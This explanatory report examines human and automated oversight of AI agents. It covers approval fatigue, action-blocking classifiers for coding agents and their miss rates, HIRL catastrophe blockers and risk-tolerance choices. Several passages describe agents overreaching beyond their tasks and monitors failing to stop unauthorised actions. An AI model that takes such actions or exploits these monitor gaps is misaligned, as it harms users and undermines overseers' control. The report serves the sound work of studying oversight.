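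This makes a good agent harder to supervise. If a pilot watches a drone make ten flights a day and one flight in 50 goes wrong, the pilot sees an emergency every five working days. If engineers improve the drone until one flight in 1,000 goes wrong, the pilot sees one every 100 working days and will probably handle it worse. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure and trust them too much.

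The simulated supervisor in the delegation model never tires. When human control carries a low penalty and the run starts with the human in charge, the learned policy leaves them in charge for almost all of it, with an average checking effort of 0.62. The vigilance findings apply only partly here, because this person is also doing the task, which holds attention better than watching does. They apply fully to a pilot whose only job is to watch a screen. It is better for the agent to call the person when it needs help, as in ThriftyDAgger's fleet study, provided the agent can recognise when it needs help.

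### Approving what an agent proposes

Many software agents ask a person to approve individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. The agent waits for an answer, so the person does not have to take over suddenly. But this can produce many requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

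Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured how often people block dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The hospital technician who clears forty requests an hour would reach 50 in 75 minutes.

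Requiring human approval as well as the automated check would have helped very little. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the check allowed, so requiring both would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, in a practice environment where a bad command could not harm anything the testers cared about, so they might be more careful at work. But Anthropic's data from real users also suggest that many approvals are reflexive. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, whereas they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so 97 per cent is not an error rate. Still, the contrast suggests that people judge a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

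Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of the sessions with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to use and may have used each for different work.

People without a technical background also let many overreaching actions through, even when each request describes the action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action, a second saw only the actions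 a model flagged, and a third set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when asked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model, which refers some to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

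The model flagged all seven extra actions, so every failure in the second group came from a person who saw the request and approved it. Removing the routine requests did not make people more careful with the rest. In the third group, people set 81 per cent of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until they were most likely to say yes. A hospital that gives the drone standing permission for some flights should therefore also specify which flights it forbids, rather than leave all the others to a dispatcher.

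Some people in this experiment presumably wanted the extra service they approved, so not every approval was an error. For example, nearly 90 per cent of those who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would regret. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment, so its results are less reliable than those of the other two.

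Skill and awareness of risk do not ensure that people check an agent's actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most of the code an agent writes, 61 per cent often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The share was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43 per cent among those who did not. Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. The developers were describing their own habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look can be sensible.

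Supervising agents is also tiring, even when they save work. In the same survey, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that how closely people check agents depends on trust, time pressure and likely consequences. It warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since people may just be tired.

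As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to interrupting when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that this rises to over 40 per cent with experience, while interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and they notice some kinds less reliably than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily caught mistakes that made a test fail, but often missed those that passed every check, while remaining confident in their work. The delegation model's false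 beliefs are often of this second kind, so its assumption that the supervisor sees every incident immediately is doubtful.

Human oversight helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. However, they also finished fewer tasks and gave less attention to the rest of the page. Stopping at the first surprise is reasonable on a shopping site, but not when a drone is halfway across a ridge.

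### When a handover lowers the risk

Let a be the chance of harm if the agent stays in control, h the chance of harm once the human has control, and s the risk that the transition adds. For small probabilities, a handover lowers the risk if

h + s < a

All three have to apply to the same situation. If the drone calls the pilot only in bad wind, the pilot's crash rate over a whole year is a poor estimate of h. The rate should also be for the pilot who answers the call, who may be late in a shift.

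The hovering drone from the previous section faces a 2 per cent risk if it crosses the ridge and a 0.3 per cent risk for each minute it waits. The waiting times and crash rates in the table are illustrative.

| Who takes over | Risk in control (h) | Risk of the wait (s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot no better than the drone, 30 seconds | 2% | 0.15% | 2.15% |
| Better pilot, 30 seconds | 1% | 0.15% | 1.15% |
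| Better pilot at the end of a shift, 2 minutes | 1.6% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Better pilot, 10 minutes | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Automatic landing on clear ground, at once | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The better pilot is worth waiting for only if they take over within about three minutes and twenty seconds, and this limit doesn't account for any mistakes they make just after taking control.

Handing over control also has to reduce risk by enough to justify the person's time. At the usual cost of 1, h + s has to be about half a percentage point below a, though a principal who gives crashes more weight would accept a smaller reduction.

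The calculation is different when a person reviews the agent's plans without taking control. If the reviewer stops a share d of the dangerous actions, a risk of a falls to a × (1 − d). Suppose 20 drones in every 1,000 have a loose rotor that shows up in a photograph taken before take-off. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6 per cent, a reviewer would let about 17 of the 20 fly. At the automated check's rate of 89 per cent, about 2 would fly. Detection rates for computer commands may not carry over to rotors, but the example shows how much the remaining risk depends on d.

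In the gust case, no reviewer can achieve a useful d, because the flights that will crash look exactly like those that won't. A reviewer who refuses a tenth of all flights prevents a tenth of the crashes and a tenth of the deliveries. The only choice left is whether to accept such flights at all, and people can make it in advance with a standing permission instead of relying on a tired reviewer.

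### When a non-human fallback does better

A non-human fallback is the better choice when its h + s is lower than a person's. This is most likely when the danger develops faster than a person can respond, when calls are too rare or too frequent for people to stay careful, and when a safe action is simple enough to program. Automatic landing on clear ground meets all these conditions. Automatic landing would do badly over water or a crowd, where someone has to judge which option is least bad.

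Automated checks also make mistakes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier finding that its check missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions in real use. The paper then tested the check on 128 requests that left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Yan notes that automated systems let through some actions in this benchmark that they should have referred to a person. Such a system can be very good at recognising a destructive command and still fail to identify whether the user meant to include the main database.

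A sensible arrangement therefore lets software handle the fast, repetitive cases and leaves people a few decisions they have time to consider. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and its automated check returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Setting up this division also takes human work, including labelling examples to train an automatic blocker.

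## Human action blockers during training

An automatic blocker has to learn from someone which actions to stop. Saunders and colleagues had a person teach one while an agent learned to play Atari games. They wanted the agent to learn without a single catastrophe. Trial and error cannot achieve this, because an agent that learns only from rewards has to try a harmful action, or one much like it, before learning to avoid that action.

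### The scheme step by step

They call the scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state of the game and proposes an action.
2. A person who watches every step decides whether the action is catastrophic.
3. If it is not, it goes ahead. If it is, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of the usual reward.
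4. The system records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
5. A classifier, the blocker, trains on these records to predict the person's decisions. Once it does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves and the blocker oversees the agent from then on.

An action counts as catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, the overseer can tolerate a learner that drives too slowly, but not one that hits a pedestrian.

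The scheme works with any learning method because it operates between the agent and its environment. A blocker trained alongside one agent can also be used with another. In Pong, the blocker prevented every catastrophe when used with several agents it had not been trained alongside, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

A blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a threshold. It can miss a catastrophe or raise a false alarm about a harmless action. Since a miss is much worse here, the designers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

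### Results in three games

Nobody minds if a program loses a life in an Atari game, so Saunders and colleagues had to stipulate what would count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The blocker replaced the move with "up".
- In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The blocker let the agent move but not fire.
- In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The agent had to choose again until it proposed something the blocker allowed.

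Two members of the team oversaw the agents for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders there were no catastrophes, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

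The Road Runner result took two attempts. With the first blocker, deaths were rare initially but later rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight, because the agent had found states that the blocker misclassified. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 20, compared with a factor of only 2.5 for the first blocker.

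### Why punishment alone does not last

A simpler method would be to punish catastrophes heavily and let the agent learn to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues tested this too. A person blocked catastrophes at first, but afterwards the agent only received a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in none of the three games did the rate seem to be heading for zero. (The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence, because the learning method there capped the size of every reward and penalty.)

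In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the danger zone soon has no recent experience of it, and further training can then overwrite what it learned there.

To test this explanation, the team counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe with the blocker in place. Some attempts might have come from randomness in how the agent picks its moves, so the team turned off the randomness and the learning separately.

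| How the agent picks moves | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always its top choice | Yes | 0.079 |
| Partly at random | No | 0.003 |
| Always its top choice | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. It attempted a catastrophe about once in 13 games, and the attempts became rarer only when the learning stopped. The probability the ordinary agent assigned to a catastrophic move also kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, long after the agent had mastered the game. This is good evidence of forgetting, though it comes from one game and one learning method.

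When an agent relapses under a permanent blocker, the blocker stops the move and the agent receives another penalty, from which it relearns to avoid the danger. Without the blocker, it relearns this from a real catastrophe. An agent whose training has ended does not forget in this way, so the argument for permanent blocking is strongest for agents that keep learning in use. The argument does not depend on chance, since the agent could have avoided every one of these catastrophes.

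### The cost in human hours

The time a person spends overseeing the agent is

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

The total was this small because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. An agent that has learned to avoid them takes much longer to supervise in this way. Once the Pong agent had learned to do so, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples to train the blocker would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

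Dangers that are hard to reach have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player can fall off ledges in many rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to find them all, which would take a person at least a year to watch. Even in Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay left of the left-hand barrier after the overseer blocked it from shooting that barrier, so it rarely produced examples involving the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

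If a blocker has to spot loose rotors and 20 in every 1,000 drones have one, ρ is 50. At ten seconds per photograph, a person would need about 17 hours to find 120 examples of the fault. If better maintenance lowers the rate to one in 1,000, finding them would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The labels would probably get worse too, because people are less likely to notice rare faults.

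The hospital could shorten this by loosening rotors on purpose and photographing them. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early. They also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the rule for when to call must then detect every new kind of catastrophe without the overseer's help.

### What a blocking label means when the risk is irreducible

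Every catastrophe in these games could be avoided at the last moment because a harmless action was always available. The overseer did not need to be good at the game, only to see that a catastrophe was about to happen. Each label was therefore a factual judgment, and two attentive overseers would nearly always have agreed.

Whether to block a flight with a 2 per cent chance of crashing depends on how much risk the overseer will accept. An overseer who judges by the average return would let it go, and would send the truck instead only if the chance of a crash were above 2.9 per cent. Judging by the 5% CVaR lowers that threshold to about 0.14 per cent, so the overseer would block the flight. A blocker trained on either set of labels would learn that overseer's tolerance for risk, even though nobody had stated it as a number.

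The hospital could instead label past flights by whether they crashed. A well-trained classifier would then give every flight over the ridge a score of about 0.02, because its inputs don't distinguish the flights that will crash from those that won't. The score would estimate the probability of a crash, but the threshold would have to set how much risk is acceptable. A threshold of 0.029 would make the blocker risk-neutral, and one of 0.0014 would make it as cautious as the 5% CVaR.

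When the people labelling actions disagree, the threshold can determine whose judgement the blocker follows. Suppose two dispatchers each label half of the flights over the ridge, and one allows them all while the other blocks them all. The classifier then gives these flights a score of about 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 blocks every flight, as the cautious dispatcher would, while a threshold of 0.6 allows them all, as the bolder one would. A designer who raises the threshold until the agent can learn its task might therefore change how much risk the hospital accepts without realising it.

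The scheme also has difficulty when no action is safe. Suppose there is no truck, and the drone can fly over the ridge with a 2 per cent chance of crashing or along the valley with a 1.5 per cent chance. A dispatcher with a limit of 1 per cent would block both routes and have nothing to substitute. The rule used in Road Runner avoids this deadlock because it never blocks the action with the lowest score. Ideally the drone would then take the valley, since some risk is unavoidable and that route has the least. But if the dispatcher labelled both routes as blocked, both scores would be close to 1, and the difference between them might be noise. A yes-or-no label does not record which of two bad options is better. The blocker could learn this from the dispatcher's choice of substitute. Saunders and colleagues describe that approach as more general but did not use it.

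A permanent blocker's risk tolerance may also go out of date. If the hospital bought cheaper drones, so that a crash scored −50 instead of −200, flying would be better on average up to a crash rate of 10 per cent. The blocker would keep blocking flights based on the old limit until someone labelled new examples.

### Blockers that need fewer labels

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the amount of labelling. Their agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward. Early on, it generates random action sequences, uses the model to predict the total reward of each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. A person blocks dangerous actions for the first 1,000 steps, then a classifier takes over the blocking. An ordinary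 learning method continues from the successful runs.

They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. The table compares blockers trained on data from the planning agent and from an ordinary agent in the second world. Recall is the share of catastrophic actions that the blocker stops, and precision is the share of blocked actions that were catastrophic.

| Steps labelled by a person | Planning agent: recall | Planning agent: precision | Ordinary agent: recall | Ordinary agent: precision |
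|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69.4% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

A blocker can achieve high recall by blocking almost everything. At 750 steps, the ordinary agent's blocker missed no unsafe actions, but its accuracy was only 55 per cent, which implies that it also blocked nearly nine in ten safe actions. The blocker trained on the planning agent's data was more selective at every dataset size.

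In the fire world, the ordinary method caused 162 catastrophes during training without a blocker and 54 with one, while the planning method caused 49 without and 7 with. In the water world, the ordinary method caused 188 without and 157 with, and the planning method caused 100 without and 22 with. The 22 catastrophes are surprising because that blocker, trained on 1,000 steps, had perfect recall on its test data. The agent presumably reached situations that the test data did not cover, so perfect recall on such data is weak support for removing the overseer.

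### Learning from takeovers

Other researchers had a person take the controls and the agent learn from what the person did. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform. Four people first demonstrated landings, then watched the drone try and took over when it went wrong. After ten demonstrations and ten attempts with a person ready to take over, the drone succeeded 90.25 per cent of the time. With 20 demonstrations and no takeovers, it succeeded 76.25 per cent of the time, even though it had more human data to learn from. Takeovers alone produced the worst results, because the drone began with random behaviour.

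Takeovers probably helped because they showed the drone how to recover from its own mistakes, and good demonstrations rarely include such recoveries. But someone had to watch throughout, and the gain came from skill that the drone could learn. Goecks and colleagues mention that a person might have to correct for gusts when the drone moves from simulation to the real world, but this would work only for gusts that a pilot can handle.

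*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces how later methods made more use of takeovers. HG-DAgger (2019) let the supervisor decide when to step in and trained the robot to copy the corrections. RLIF (2024) treated the start of each takeover as a negative reward, so the corrections no longer had to be nearly perfect. HIL-SERL (2025) combined human corrections with reinforcement learning on physical robots.

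*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) removed the reward. When a person takes over, the method trains the robot to assign a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it had been about to take. It then spreads these values to earlier steps, so the robot also learns to avoid what leads to a takeover. With about seven minutes of supervision, a wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using camera images. It got past fixed obstacles in 85 per cent of 20 trials and past a walking person in 90 per cent, and it stopped correctly every time someone stepped out in front of it. A robot that only copied a similar amount of human driving succeeded 50, 45 and 60 per cent of the time on the same three tests.

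This method treats a takeover as a sign of what the person prefers, but doesn't measure how strong the preference is. The robot's action gets a value of −1 whether the takeover prevents an otherwise certain collision or a 2 per cent risk of one. A takeover also may not indicate danger. In a simulated driving test, Peng and colleagues used a program as the supervisor. It took over whenever the agent chose an action that the program itself was unlikely to choose, and it crashed in about 10 per cent of its own drives. An agent that learns from such a supervisor learns its habits, including the risky ones.

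### An automated intervener

UniIntervene++ automates most of the takeovers. A scheduler chooses one of three controllers to run for a stretch of time. One is the robot's own learned policy. Another steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration. The third is a hand-structured program that locates objects and combines basic movements such as gripping and holding. The scheduler learns by trial and error which controller leads to the most reward after penalties for each call for assistance and for time. A person can still override any of the three.

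A scheduler that always chose the most reliable controller would never detect improvements in the robot's own policy. Lin and colleagues therefore make the robot work without assistance at regular intervals, lengthening these periods if it does well and shortening them if it strays too far from the demonstrated path. HIRL has no such periods, because its blocker keeps control however good the agent becomes.

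They used a real robot arm to compare the system with three others on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| Method | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, with a human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, guided by one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene, trained beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

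Human control fell by much more than success rose, and success was measured over 60 test runs per task. One of the two programs or a person was still in control for 56 per cent of the training steps, and success fell to zero on two tasks where the team removed the hand-structured program. As the robot learned to move a ring, its own policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent. The 0.77 per cent measures how often a person was in control and does not include time spent standing by.

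Because of the fee, such a scheduler would call a pilot only if the pilot was better than the drone. It also maximises expected reward, so it would not call one merely because the worst possible outcome was very bad. The person with the override has to judge when to intervene for that reason.

### Classifiers that screen software agents

Automatic blocking is now part of everyday work with coding agents. Anthropic made its action classifier the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started with the classifier on by 12 November, while unattended sessions still started in manual mode.

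The classifier does a similar job to HIRL's blocker, but it is a language model that follows written rules rather than one trained on a single overseer's decisions. It has more than twenty default rules, which users can change, covering actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside the user's systems and turning off logging. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

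Anthropic divides the screening into two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, much like HIRL's low threshold. The second reasons carefully about whatever the first has flagged. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, but it raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

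If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at these rates the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Using the first stage alone therefore adds roughly 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it stops, which makes sense only if a miss is at least that many times worse than a false alarm.

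*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for its coding agent, Codex. Most actions run inside a restricted environment without review. A separate agent reviews those that need to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security.

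Error rates vary greatly with the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on the stress test that used 128 requests with unclear scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions, and Anthropic's system let through most of those that the judges considered unauthorised or too risky. The system allows certain kinds of action automatically, so some of these never reached the classifier, but the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of those that did. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares models that check actions against a written policy. For the twelve models in the table below, both kinds of error fell when the policy included examples of allowed and forbidden actions as well as definitions.

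| Screener and test | Harmful or forbidden actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, from Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's system on unclear requests, from besthub.dev | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Twelve models, policy with definitions, from *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* | 10.6–25.0% | 0.6–3.0% |
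| The same models, policy with examples | 1.5–5.9% | 0.3–1.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The last two rows can be compared directly, and they suggest that many errors come from missing information about what the principal accepts. A better description of this can reduce these errors even if the model gets no better at detecting danger.

### Danger and permission

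Anthropic found a similar pattern in its classifier's misses. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. This classifier's decision to block therefore depends on whether the user authorised the action as well as on how risky it is.

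*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether screeners can distinguish permitted operations from forbidden ones. It put the same operation, such as a refund, in four situations, and the agent had valid permission in only two. A screener that judges only how dangerous refunds are would be wrong in two of the four. Of eight screeners tested on 160 cases, two made no mistakes. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. One that checked only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

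A low rate of harm can also hide a screener that is not working. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a detailed review, it failed to give a usable decision in about three quarters of cases. The system blocked all of these, so it looked strict while judging very little. Adding a second screener does not easily fix this. In another test with 1,215 requests, doing so prevented one wrong approval but also blocked 171 more requests that the rules allowed.

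The same drone flight, with the same 2 per cent risk, could be acceptable on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday if the hospital's standing permission expired in between. A blocker trained only on weather and crash records would treat the two flights alike.

### Seeing the effect before deciding

Most screeners judge an action by its description. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built one that first runs each command in an isolated environment and shows a language model what changed. If the model approves, the system keeps the result, and if not, it restores the earlier state. (This is not the group that surveyed developers about their approval habits.)

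In 682 tasks where carrying out a reasonable request could do damage, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with this screener, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems and 19.7 per cent with no screening. In a second test, the harmful and harmless versions of a command looked identical. The screener reduced harm from 71.6 to 7.8 per cent of tasks and blocked 1 per cent of the harmless versions. When the same model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions.

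This approach can handle chance as well as missing knowledge. The command runs only once, so even if its outcome is partly random, the screener judges the outcome that occurred and can still undo it. If a hospital could undo flights, it would keep the successful ones and replace each crash with a truck, averaging 9.88, the same as with a perfect forecast of the gust. Wu and colleagues can restore only what happens inside the isolated environment, so they cut off its network access to keep anything from leaving before the screener decides. A drone that has hit the ridge cannot be restored, so its screener has to accept or refuse the 2 per cent risk before take-off.

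## Whose tolerance for risk the agent should follow

Someone has to accept or refuse the drone's 2 per cent risk before take-off. Two directors who agree on every figure can still disagree about this, because a risk-neutral director would fly the drone while a cautious one would send the truck. Neither has miscalculated, so the agent needs another basis for choosing between them.

### Why reasonable people differ

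Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, each outcome has a utility, and people should choose the option with the highest average utility. The theory allows some caution about money. If each extra pound matters less than the one before, a certain £100 can be better than an even chance of £300, although the gamble averages £150. But if 10, 4 and −200 already measure how good or bad the outcomes are for the hospital, the theory requires flying.

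Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "pure" risk aversion for any caution beyond this. Designers normally rule it out without discussing it, because they build agents to maximise an average. Economists often define utility more loosely, as any set of numbers that reproduces a person's choices. On that definition, the utilities themselves can reflect the cautious director's attitude to risk.

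Some common preferences can't be represented by any assignment of utilities to outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade, giving up an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Refusing it in the first choice and accepting it in the second is inconsistent with expected utility theory.

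The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory does allow this. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

value = worst + r(chance of at least the middle) × (middle − worst) + r(chance of the best) × (best − middle)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less unless they are certain. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million about 0.012, which matches the preferences most people report.

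For the drone, the formula reduces to −200 + r(0.98) × 210. Squaring the probability gives the rank-based measure that valued flying at about 1.7. A much less cautious director, who treats a 98 per cent chance of success as if it were 97 per cent, values flying at 3.7 and still prefers the truck.

Most people are risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent neutral and 6 to 15 per cent risk-seeking, depending on the condition. These results describe how people choose, and a defender of expected utility can reply that most of them choose badly. One standard argument is that people who maximise the average outcome do better in the long run, but whether the long run matters depends on how many gambles the decision covers.

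### The moral proxy problem

An artificial agent that can't itself be morally responsible acts on behalf of a human, and Thoma calls the question of which human the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for a low-level agent, the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car. It could also stand in for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of cars behave.

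Thoma argues that when there is risk, a good choice for one car may not be good for a thousand, even if no car affects any other. Where the cars do affect one another, as in traffic jams, every owner can see the benefit of a common setting and agree to it.

In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can attend only one of two accidents. At the first it will certainly save one person, and at the second it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5), but many people would choose the first, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. Suppose instead that a designer has to set one rule for 100 independent cases like this. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with a chance below 0.5 per cent of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the certain rescue looks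 unreasonable here.

The other case concerns a car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might well stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such incidents, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7 per cent.

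Suppose a manufacturer sells the drone to 1,000 hospitals, each of which will face the gust once. A hospital may reasonably refuse its one flight. But if the crashes are independent, the 1,000 flights total 5,800 on average, compared with 4,000 for the trucks, and the flights do worse than the trucks only if at least 29 drones crash, which has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. A director who squares probabilities, and so values one flight at 1.7, would value all 1,000 together at about 5,300 and accept them. Such a director would prefer flying once the decision covers about 80 flights.

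Some cautious attitudes change more slowly, or not at all. Under the 5% CVaR, 1,000 flights taken as one total are worth about 3,800, still slightly less than the trucks, although 2,000 flights are worth more. Someone with the exponential utility behind the entropic measure never changes. With β at 0.005, each flight is worth 2.7 and a thousand are worth 2,700, so this person refuses them all despite a 97 per cent chance that flying would do better. Thoma traces the puzzle to the economist Paul Samuelson, who pointed out in 1963 that refusing one such gamble while accepting many is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Nobody in Thoma's cases is inconsistent, because the person who refuses one gamble is not the one who accepts a thousand.

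A manufacturer has reason to be risk-neutral only if it cares about the total result across all flights. At least one crash among 1,000 flights is practically certain, since the chance of none is about one in 600 million. A company that dreads news coverage of even one crash would therefore be more cautious than any of its customers. Thoma's argument assumes that the designer considers the overall result, as a public regulator should.

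Both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. Designers who copy the caution of individual users knowingly choose a rule that will almost certainly produce worse results overall. If they impose risk neutrality instead, the agent makes choices its users would reject even after careful thought, and a company or government takes over decisions that people used to make for themselves.

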